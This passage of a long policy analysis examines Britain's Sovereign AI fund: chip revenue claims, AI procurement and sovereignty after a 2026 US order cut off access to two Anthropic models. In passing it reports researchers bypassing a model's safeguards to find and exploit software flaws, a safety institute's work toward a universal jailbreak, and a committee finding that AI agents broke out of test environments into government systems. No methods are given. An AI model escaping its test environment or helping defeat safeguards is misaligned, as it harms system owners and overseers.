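The evidence that makers adopt sooner is weaker. American companies build most of the leading models, but Microsoft estimated that only about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025. That placed the United States 24th in the world, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 64%. American companies may be ahead in reorganising their businesses around AI, which is different from using a chatbot. But unlike steam engines, most AI products become available abroad within days.

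### Would 5% of the chip market bring Britain $50 billion?

Kendall's most specific economic claim is about chips. In both her April speech on security and her London Tech Week speech, she said the AI chip market was growing by 30% a year and would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. Winning 5% of it, she said, would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. Stan (2026) gave the revenue as £37 billion in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*. That August, when the fund invested in OLIX, the UK government repeated the claim in *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*.

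The multiplication is correct, but the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) applied the same $1 trillion figure to the whole semiconductor industry in 2030, including the chips in cars and phones, citing a 2022 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. The Council for Science and Technology expected AI chips to make up just over half of that market, or a little more than $500 billion. If AI chip sales grew 30% a year, they would pass $1 trillion in about 2033, which fits Kendall's "early 2030s", although the council's forecast stopped at 2030. McKinsey made its forecast before the boom in AI spending, so the market may be larger than any of these figures.

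The 5% is an aspiration, and Kendall did not say how Britain would reach it. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer that is Britain's most valuable company, reported revenue of about $4 billion for the year to March 2025. To reach 5%, British companies would need to sell 12 times that amount in AI chips alone.

A larger problem is that revenue overstates what a country earns from an industry. The country earns the value added, which is sales minus the goods and services that companies buy in, and this is also what counts towards GDP. British AI chip companies would design their chips at home and pay factories overseas to make them, as Nvidia does, so part of every sale would go abroad. The council sensibly recommended this approach because designing a leading chip costs $50 million to $100 million, whereas a factory costs about $20 billion.

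The table shows how much might be left. One column uses the 75% gross margin of today's dominant supplier, and the other 50%, in case competition increases as the council expects. Both assume that half of the remaining activity takes place in Britain, which may be generous, since most of Arm's employees work abroad.

| $ billion a year | 75% gross margin | 50% gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by British companies | 50 | 50 |
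| Cost of making the chips, mostly abroad | 12.5 | 25 |
| Left for staff, other costs and profit | 37.5 | 25 |
| Amount arising in Britain, if half | about 19 | 12.5 |

Britain would therefore gain perhaps $12 billion to $19 billion, or 0.3% to 0.5% of its present GDP, and somewhat less after paying for American design software. That would be a major success for any industrial policy. But Britain could gain about as much by using AI to make the whole economy 0.5% more productive.

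The promise of tens of thousands of jobs is plausible, though it conflicts with the hope of very high profits. Sales of $50 billion would require only about 14,000 people worldwide at Nvidia's revenue per employee in its 2025 financial year, but about 100,000 at Arm's. Many of the recruits would come from other skilled work, so the economy would gain only the increase in what they produce.

### The AI Hardware Plan and the promise to buy British chips

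The plan lists about £1.1 billion of spending. Two-thirds of it, £750 million, is for a new public supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. The British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a hardware fund run by the American investor Playground Global, the bank's largest commitment to any fund. The rest is £120 million to help companies build and test prototypes of their designs, £80 million for training and £18 million for research into secure hardware. Sovereign AI will support the plan by giving priority to computing companies when it spends its own £500 million.

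The government will use £400 million of the supercomputer money to buy specialised chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. It set aside £150 million of this for an advance market commitment, up from the £100 million it had promised in November 2025. The buyer in such a commitment promises to buy a product that may not exist yet, provided it meets an agreed standard. Ministers modelled the idea on Britain's purchase of Covid vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The government will spend the other £250 million on more chips once the most successful designs have reached the market.

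Buying British chips supports the industry for less than the purchase price, because the government needs computers anyway. The subsidy is only the difference between that price and the cost of equally useful chips from elsewhere. A startup with a working system in a national supercomputer can also show it to larger customers, which may help it more than another investor would. But researchers could find the machines harder to use, since they have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips.

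The plan promised the first contracts by summer, but the government did not announce them until 7 December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported that the £146.8 million went to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) predicted 450 new jobs. A day later, the government's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) reported more than £300 million of hardware support since June.

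Kendall admitted that the original £100 million "sounds small" compared with American and Chinese spending. Even the full £400 million is about 1% of the £37 billion a year that she hopes British companies will earn, so they would have to make nearly all their sales to private customers, most of them abroad.

Britain may also run short of engineers before it runs short of money. The council proposed that companies in Britain launch 50 new AI chips in five years, which it calculated would require 12,000 more chip designers. If a tenth of the country's electronic engineering graduates went into chip design, universities would supply about 4,500. The plan raises the number of student bursaries from 300 to 500 a year and pays for more doctoral training, but these measures will not close the gap. British chip companies will have to recruit many designers from abroad or from other British employers,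 some of which need the same engineers to use AI.

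## Would British AI companies improve public services?

The government argues that Britain should help British companies supply AI to public services because AI can make those services faster and cheaper. But these benefits don't depend on British suppliers, since a hospital can buy good software from anywhere. Ministers have fairly good evidence that some AI tools help, but almost none that British tools help more than foreign ones.

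### Does AI improve public services?

In January 2026 DSIT reported that AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and that the NHS was using it to halve treatment times for stroke patients. In 22 councils, 1,000 officials were using Minute, a tool that writes up meetings. The government was also paying for a tool that it hoped would halve the time needed for the simplest planning applications.

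The stroke figure is the most persuasive, since brain tissue dies while a patient waits. The X-ray figure measures how widely hospitals use the software, but not how many cancers doctors found earlier because of it. The rollout was also slow. University College London researchers who evaluated the X-ray programme found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned, and that 23 of 66 hospital trusts were still not using the software in June 2025. Busy staff and old computer systems caused much of the delay.

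The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government's larger promises, such as a £45 billion annual saving from digitisation, damaged its credibility and demoralised civil servants. The MPs also found outdated systems across the public sector, which would hold back a British product as much as an American one.

The successful tools come from several countries. Brainomix, an Oxford company, makes stroke software that many English hospitals use, while the NHS's chest X-ray suppliers include Annalise.ai from Australia and Qure.ai from India. If the NHS had bought only British software, it would have had fewer products to choose from.

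### What would a British supplier add?

Supporters of British suppliers give four main reasons: control of data, bargaining power, continuity of service and money that stays in the country.

The concern about data comes from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. It lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever in the world they store it, according to a report by the British cloud company Civo that the House of Lords Library quoted. Civo competes with the American providers, but the law does give US authorities this power. Protecting data from it depends more on who runs the computers than on who made the AI. A British startup offers little protection if it stores its data with Amazon or Microsoft, which together have almost 80% of the UK cloud market, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK's tech sovereignty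 approach*. But the government can download a foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained model, and run it on British machines without sending any data abroad.

A stronger reason is that British companies could give the government more bargaining power. In March 2026 the tax authority, HMRC, gave Amazon's cloud business a ten-year contract worth £472 million after no other company bid, as Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reported. A buyer with only one bidder can hardly threaten to go elsewhere. British competitors would help, but so would French or more American ones, and a single dominant British supplier could charge just as much.

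Using British AI companies could either reduce or increase the risk of disruption to public services. A foreign government might cut off access to a model, which is mainly a security problem, but young companies often fail or are sold. Babylon, founded in London, gave about 100,000 NHS patients access to GPs through an app. It collapsed in 2023, and an American company bought its British business.

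A British supplier is likely to keep more of its jobs and profits in the country. But taxpayers pay more if its product is more expensive, and patients get worse care if it works less well.

### The procurement scheme

The fund's main link to public services is the August 2026 contracts competition, formally a research and development procurement scheme. Departments describe problems, and the government pays companies to develop and test possible solutions. The NHS challenge, for example, is for systems that automate routine work, coordinate care or help staff make decisions. It is the only one of the first four challenges that concerns a service most people use directly.

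Drawing on the official guidance, Salvador (2026) explains in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* that a company must first join a list of approved suppliers and then submit a full proposal. The fund's staff, the relevant department and independent technical experts assess the proposal. The winner builds a demonstrator, a version good enough to test in real conditions. The department has not promised to use the product more widely afterwards, and would have to arrange that separately.

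Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and the fund expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million. The government's April market notice, reproduced in Stotles' *Request for Information*, had proposed contracts of up to £5 million, lasting 12 to 24 months. Applicants must be small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK that develop AI there. The rules do not require British owners, so a startup owned mostly by American investors could qualify.

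The scheme also removes some common obstacles. It requires no minimum turnover or cash reserve, and companies short of money can ask for payment upfront, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). At least half of each contract's value must go directly on research and development. This requirement probably has a legal purpose, because international rules against favouring domestic suppliers largely exempt contracts for research.

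Companies keep their intellectual property, but the government gets a licence to use the outputs, data and results in the public sector. The April notice ruled out taking any share of the commercial value, whereas the fund's free computing sometimes came with an option to buy shares. The licence could help if a supplier fails or raises its prices, though the government would still need engineers to maintain the product.

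The first two awards came on 2 December. Arondite, a defence company, won £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). This should give the Ministry of Defence more bargaining power with those suppliers, but the new features extend Arondite's own platform, Cobalt, so the ministry may become dependent on Cobalt instead.

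Doubleword won £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. It hopes to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the company had already tripled efficiency on the Isambard-AI supercomputer using software alone. Most leading open-weight models come from abroad, so a British company will largely be helping the state run foreign AI more cheaply and under its own control. That may be a better use of public money than trying to replace the models.

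When the Cabinet Office announced the awards, it gave the scheme's budget as £180 million, up from the original £100 million. The extra £80 million may come from the £140 million that the Budget added to the fund, which would leave £60 million of the new money for everything else, including buying shares. The two awards use less than 3% of the £180 million, and neither was for the NHS challenge.

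### Why does a first customer matter?

A grant pays for development but does not show that anyone wants the product. A customer does, and also finds faults, explains what the product lacks and can recommend it to other buyers. Founders do not have to give up shares in return for a sale. *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, reports that founders and investors said a major early customer could transform a company's chances of raising money, especially when the company could also expect future orders. The scheme provides the customer but not the future orders, so its contracts are somewhere between a grant and a normal sale.

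The best evidence comes from a US Air Force programme that has long paid small companies for research. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. Some competitions let companies propose any technology the Air Force might find useful. Winning one of these made a company more likely to raise venture capital and win later military contracts outside the programme. Winning a competition that specified the technology in advance had no such effect.

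The British scheme is somewhere between the two types. In April the government was considering accepting any project within the fund's priority fields, alongside challenges set by departments. By August it had chosen to start with challenges alone. The NHS challenge gives companies plenty of freedom, but the one on AI agents is much more specific. The American results suggest that the fund should keep future challenges broad, or add the open route considered in April.

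The state's data may matter as much to AI companies as its money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese facial-recognition companies went on to develop more commercial software when their police contracts gave them access to more surveillance video. The NHS has data of similar value, but using patients' records to build commercial products would require more public trust than Chinese police forces needed.

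Britain has paid small companies to develop products for government departments since 2001, under what was then the Small Business Research Initiative. Those companies kept their intellectual property, as they do under the new scheme. Ministers called the new scheme "first-of-its-kind", but the main differences are that it is only for AI and belongs to a fund that can also invest in the winners.

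### How does the state buy technology now?

The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology. The £180 million scheme, spread over four years, would come to less than 0.2% of that. Ordinary purchasing could be larger than the scheme even in health AI alone. In January 2026 Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust (2026) gave notice of a planned agreement through which the NHS could buy clinical AI worth an estimated £1 billion over eight years. Being able to win that kind of work will matter more to British startups than a £2 million demonstrator.

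Much of the money now goes to a few American companies. In *Rewiring the state*, the committee named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on them. Palantir, a data analysis company, began working for the NHS during the Covid pandemic for a nominal £1. It later won a contract worth up to £330 million to run the Federated Data Platform, which combines patient and hospital data from separate systems. The Ministry of Defence also awarded it a £240 million agreement without a competition.

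Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, argued in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026) that depending on such firms weakens the government's position on price and creates a single point of failure. The committee has also examined buying through free trials, and she pointed out in a hearing that small companies often cannot afford to work for nothing.

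Her committee wanted the government to end the NHS contract at its first opportunity, in early 2027, and to build a replacement itself or buy one from a British company. In November ministers instead extended the contract to March 2029. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that they will begin formal procurement in the second half of 2027 and expect it to take 18 months. That schedule is very tight, because if procurement begins after September 2027, it will finish after the current contract is due to end, and the NHS will still have to move its data. The original terms allow extensions until 2031, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, so Palantir could stay longer than ministers now intend.

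The committee also wanted public bodies to spend a minimum share of their technology budgets with startups and small companies based and owned in Britain. It cited a similar idea from Aleksei Turobov of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, who suggested reserving a share of non-defence public spending on AI for UK-owned and UK-based companies and raising that share over time (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report*, 2026).

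A reserved share would give companies the prospect of future orders, which the fund's scheme does not. But Britain and the United States have both joined a World Trade Organization agreement that generally forbids favouring domestic suppliers in large government contracts, so ministers would have to limit the share to small contracts or find an exemption. The ownership test could also exclude companies that the fund had helped to succeed, because a British startup that raised enough money from American investors might no longer count as British-owned just when it was ready for large contracts.

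### The case for buying the best product

Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, told MPs in April 2026 that the NHS could reconsider the Palantir contract if other suppliers "can do the job better" (Digital Health, *Palantir's NHS contract could end if others 'can do the job better'*). Many people would apply the same standard to any medical tool. If foreign software finds more tumours, a hospital that buys a weaker British product harms its patients to help a company.

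Ministers say the platform passes this test. Ahmed said it had exceeded every target since its launch, and another minister said it had enabled more than 100,000 extra patients to be seen. Those figures support having a shared data platform, but they do not show that only Palantir could have built a good one.

Favouring domestic companies does not reliably make them strong. ICL, the national computer company, was created in 1968, and for more than a decade British governments gave it preference when they bought large computers. It still needed £200 million in state loan guarantees in 1981, and Japan's Fujitsu bought most of it in 1990. Strong American competition explains some of this decline. ICL later built Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system that led to hundreds of people being wrongly convicted.

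A product that is slightly better today may cost far more over ten years if the buyer cannot switch supplier. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, Bill McCluggage, a former government IT director, argued that the more serious dependence is on the Microsoft software that civil servants use every day. He described a supplier that became hard to replace through many separate purchases, each of which may have seemed sensible at the time.

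A department can account for this without considering nationality. It can include the cost of switching when it compares bids, insist on open standards and keep its data in a form that a competitor could use. British companies would then win when they were better or easier to replace. Doubleword's project should provide some of the missing evidence, because it will help the government compare the performance, cost, speed and energy use of open models with those of closed models hosted overseas, using real public-sector work.

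## Would British AI companies make the country more secure?

The security case for the fund is that Britain depends on AI that another country could cut off. The US government did this in June 2026, when it blocked foreign access to two of the best American models for nearly three weeks. Ministers were right that the dependence was dangerous, but a young company with £10 million of public money could not have replaced either model. Most of what the fund buys would help only if access were lost more gradually.

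### What does the government mean by AI sovereignty?

In her April 2026 speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Kendall described AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in the areas that matter most to the country. She said that some countries take it to mean building the whole AI stack themselves, while others take it to mean regulating AI to suit their national culture. Under her approach, Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology, but it would also seek "leverage" by becoming "an indispensable partner". The idea seems to be that countries that need something from Britain will be less willing to cut it off.

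Four months earlier she had given a different definition. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked her what sovereign AI capability meant, how much of it Britain had and how the government would measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that it was about having what Britain needs "to become a global leader in AI", and listed what the government was spending. She did not say how much capability Britain had or how she would measure it. Leading in AI is also different from being safe. A country could lead the world in one kind of chip and still lose access to every leading model overnight. Having several suppliers and a good backup might keep a country safe even if it led in nothing.

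An MP set a stricter test in March 2026, which was that a foreign power could not switch the technology off. The definition in Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* is stricter still and covers only infrastructure that is located, operated and legally governed entirely within one country.

Supporters of a strict test often cite the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, so its exact role remains in dispute. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The case made European governments worry that an American political decision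 could disrupt their own offices.

Almost every country fails the strict test. Even the United States fails it for chips, since Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Kendall's test is too easy to pass, because any new supplier or alliance reduces dependence a little. A more useful test is how long hospitals, banks and the armed forces could keep working after a cut-off, and how much worse their tools would be.

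### How did the United States cut off access in 2026?

On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

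| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | What it meant for British users |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic switched off both models worldwide |
| 25–26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models, and let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | No general access to any of these models |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on Anthropic | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider foreign access to Mythos 5 |
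| By 8 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release | OpenAI could offer it to everyone |

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices. The government approved each of the roughly 20 companies that got early access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice. This made little difference to British customers, who could not use the new model either way. But OpenAI only delayed a product that nobody yet relied on. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared the model after the Commerce Department tested it further.

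The order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* finds Anthropic's defence hard to reconcile with its marketing, since the company had presented the model as exceptionally dangerous and then called the bypass trivial. Both claims could be true if, as Anthropic maintains, the bypass reached only the model's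 more ordinary abilities.

Lutnick's department used an "is informed" letter, which under American export rules can notify a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to nearly all foreigners. Customers who use a model online receive its answers but not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. An American company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. But the weak legal basis gave British users little protection,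 because the order took effect within hours and lawsuits take months.

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, as it later did. Starmer saw Trump days later at the G7 summit in France. European leaders did not discuss the order when they met Trump and the AI companies there, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

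Access returned after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the US government earlier access to some future models. Anthropic did not mention British lobbying in its account of the settlement.

The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning. The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and earlier models still worked. Cyber defenders had more to lose. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some American organisations regained access while foreign ones were still waiting. An order covering every American model would do far more harm than the one in June if it came after British organisations had spent years building on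 those models.

### What did MPs conclude?

A week after the American controls ended, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) concluded from them that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies (quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). The MPs' inquiry was mainly about how Britain uses science in its foreign policy, and had concentrated on health, quantum technology and space.

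They thought the restrictions proved the weakness of Kendall's idea of leverage, that Britain can be sovereign without owning the whole stack. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said that leverage "may not be sufficient", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Two days after publication, she told the Commons that the ban had proved there was "actually a kill switch" (transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026).

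The committee asked the government to define technological sovereignty, especially for AI, and to say how far Britain should rely on its own companies, individual partners and groups of allies. It also wanted ministers to identify the most important supply-chain dependencies and use that analysis to guide investment and purchasing. The government already sorts technologies into those Britain should own, develop with others or simply have access to, but Onwurah said these categories were too broad to guide decisions.

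Ministers had refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities they wanted. The MPs replied that this secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but left British companies "in the dark". Their argument is persuasive for broad priorities, because an investor needs to know whether the state wants British chips, but less persuasive for a detailed list of which services would fail first, because an attacker would find that useful.

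Kendall had partly answered on 8 July, when she told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. This was clearer than her earlier statements but also much more ambitious, since £500 million would not pay for a company that could compete in all three. Her department ceased to exist later that month, and ministers were still dividing up its work in early September, when the government's two-month deadline for answering the committee's report fell. In October the Council for Science and Technology was still urging the government to produce an AI sovereignty plan, warning that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

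### Which layers could a small British supplier protect?

A company that rents a model over the internet can lose access within hours, whereas a chip in a British data centre keeps working for years after its maker refuses to sell any more. Britain already accepts the slower risk in its nuclear deterrent. The United States maintains the Trident missiles, but Britain can fire them without American permission, so losing that help would weaken the deterrent gradually. Judged by how quickly a cutoff would do harm, models and cloud services are the most urgent risk in AI, but the government has put most of its new money into hardware.

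British chip companies would help Britain add computing power if foreign suppliers ran short or charged too much. They would help less against a hostile American government, because startups such as Fractile and OLIX need overseas factories to make their chips and the industry relies on American design software. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped the main suppliers of that software from selling to China for about five weeks, again by writing to individual companies. The American government could therefore obstruct a British chip almost as easily as it could withhold an American one. The fund's largest cheque would also cover only about a quarter of the cost of designing even the cheapest leading chip, so private investors would have to pay the rest.

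A data centre in Britain is still exposed to American orders if an American company runs it. A British operator would be safer, but £10 million buys little computing power. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has about 5,400 processors. If a large open-weight model needs 16 processors, Isambard could run about 340 copies at once. That might be enough for the government's most essential work, provided researchers gave up their time on the machine, but it would not meet the needs of the rest of the economy.

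No British company makes a model to rival Fable 5, and training one would cost far more than the fund can offer. The fund can only add a little to a large private funding round, as it did with Ineffable Intelligence. A group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans in June, according to RUSI, for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, but it would still need foreign chips.

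Open-weight models are a much cheaper backup, and nobody can switch off a copy that Britain has already downloaded. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. But a Chinese developer could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that testers miss, or stop releasing new versions. RUSI notes that open models have come close to the best closed ones on some cybersecurity tests but remain behind on the hardest attacks. Open models would therefore be a better backup for ordinary office work than for cyber defence, where having the newest model matters most.

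British applications offer little protection unless they can switch models, because one that runs on a single American model stops working when that model does. In June, a company using Fable 5 could have moved to one of Anthropic's older models, but if the American order had been wider, it would have needed a model controlled by someone outside the United States. Software for switching costs relatively little to develop, so small sums achieve the most here. The fund's first two public contracts, with Arondite and Doubleword, together cost £5.1 million and pay for switching between models and for running open ones in Britain. They would probably help more in a sudden cut-off than the same money spent on shares in a chip designer.

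### Does Britain have anything worth withholding?

Leverage works only if the other country needs what Britain supplies, cannot soon get it elsewhere and believes Britain would withhold it. China met all these conditions in 2025 with rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and American factories ran short when it restricted exports. The United States lifted its ban on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore supplies.

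A monopoly does not always give a smaller ally the same power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Yet the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block their export to China before ASML had delivered any there. The machines' American parts helped it do so.

Arm is Britain's best candidate for an AI company that makes the country more secure. Kendall called its processor design the most widely used on earth, found in almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. Nvidia, Amazon and Google all use Arm's technology in processors for data centres. The British government also has some control over Arm's exports. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to sell its most powerful designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse permission.

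But Arm's customers already hold long licences, and Nvidia's reportedly lasts 20 years. A British ban would stop them from getting new designs, but they could keep using the old ones and in time move to a rival technology. The ban would immediately harm Britain's leading chip designer. It might also drive Arm abroad, since its majority owner is the Japanese company SoftBank, its shares trade in New York and many of its engineers work in America. Britain might threaten a ban in a very serious conflict, but nobody would have believed such a threat in a three-week dispute over two models. Arm also took decades to reach this position, so the fund's chip companies are unlikely to give Britain similar leverage soon.

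Kendall's other example was the AI Security Institute, which had checked Anthropic's claims about the original Mythos model in April. The institute also tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal* (Holly, 2026) reports that the institute made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", a method that would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of task. Britain lost access to Fable 5 three days after the launch.

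In September Anthropic reportedly let American bodies, but not the institute, test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), but it needed the company's agreement to do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to demand access among the gaps in British policy.

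The European Union does have legal powers to evaluate models, but they did not protect its access either. It lost access to Mythos in June, days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

If the institute refused to test American models, it would deprive their makers of a useful second opinion but also cut off Britain's best source of information about them. The information and goodwill that Britain gains from the institute are valuable, but they give ministers little leverage.

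American companies' need for foreign customers probably restrained Washington more than anything Britain supplied. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter against it. Customers have more influence when they can go elsewhere. A British alternative would help even if it were not the best in the world, as long as a bank or a government department could realistically move to it. This is a better security argument for the fund than the prospect of becoming indispensable, but it requires companies far larger than those the fund usually backs.

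### Are there better ways to reduce the risk?

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, favours "managed interdependence". It argues that no country can own the whole AI stack, so each should decide which dependencies it can accept and reduce the others. The Tony Blair Institute takes a similar position, and Kendall's policy is close to it. This approach is affordable. One way of pursuing it, dividing work between Anthropic and OpenAI, protects a customer if one company fails but gives much less protection from the US government, which restricted both companies' newest models within two weeks in June. Britain also needs a supplier outside the United States, or models that it has already downloaded.

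The Center for Data Innovation, another American think tank, regards much of the sovereignty movement as protectionism. Its parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, but the argument deserves an answer. Governments that favour domestic suppliers may pay more for worse products and provoke other countries into favouring their own. This is a reason not to reserve public contracts for British-owned companies, but a much weaker objection to the fund, which does not stop anyone from buying American AI. The argument also depends on foreign suppliers remaining available, which has been harder to take for granted since June.

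Others want Britain to build much more of the AI stack itself. Holly fears that the United States could ration AI to other countries, which would threaten the whole British economy. Full self-sufficiency would be the surest protection, but a single factory for leading chips costs about $20 billion, roughly 30 times the fund's original budget. Britain would also remain exposed during the many years it took to build everything.

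Cooperation among middle powers, meaning sizeable countries other than the United States and China, is more promising. Kendall proposed that they invest together where they share an advantage and test AI systems together. She modelled this on the Quantum Development Group, in which 13 countries cooperate on quantum technology. Chatham House argued that middle powers could pool their limited resources to build AI and prepare for a shared crisis.

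Britain alone lacks leverage, but a group made up of Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea would have it. Their combined economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

They have not yet spent money on that scale. The joint quantum project with Germany that Kendall mentioned is worth £6 million. They also have reasons to act alone, since Washington can exempt one country at a time. When the order came in June, Starmer's government asked for an exemption for Britain and was refused. The refusal may have strengthened the case for acting together by showing that even a close ally could not count on special treatment.

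### Would a pause be a "double betrayal"?

Kendall ended her RUSI speech by rejecting calls, including some in Parliament, to pause AI. She called a pause a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other countries would keep developing the technology to their own advantage.

She was right about Britain stopping alone. Britain has no company at the frontier of general-purpose models, so pausing would barely slow global progress and would hold back its own industry. But many supporters of a pause want an international agreement that also binds the United States and China, which her argument does not cover. In June, Anthropic repeated calls for a global pause, according to Chatham House, which described the idea as unacceptable to the Trump administration.

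Kendall was mainly worried that Britain would lose access to AI or control over it. Supporters of a pause worry more about what the most capable systems could do, such as helping someone make a weapon or acting against their developers' wishes. British ownership would not remove those dangers, and they could become harder to control if another country joined the race to the frontier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that frontier models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It said AI agents had already broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems, and it listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in policy.

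Britain could back its own AI companies and still support an international pause. A global pause would need the United States and China to agree and to check each other's compliance. Britain cannot make them do so, but the AI Security Institute's experience would be useful in designing the checks, and the fund could invest in companies that build the tools, since AI safety is one of its priorities. If the pause covered only the training of more powerful general-purpose models, most of the fund's companies could carry on.

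## Is £500 million a lot beside £6 billion of venture capital?

The fund's £500 million is about 8% of the £6 billion that British AI startups raised in 2025, but it has to last about four years, and probably less than half of it will buy shares. In a typical year, it will invest roughly 1% of that £6 billion. That can make a large difference to a company raising £7 million but almost none to one raising £1 billion. In the first half of 2026, most investment went to companies raising very large sums.

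### Where does the £6 billion come from?

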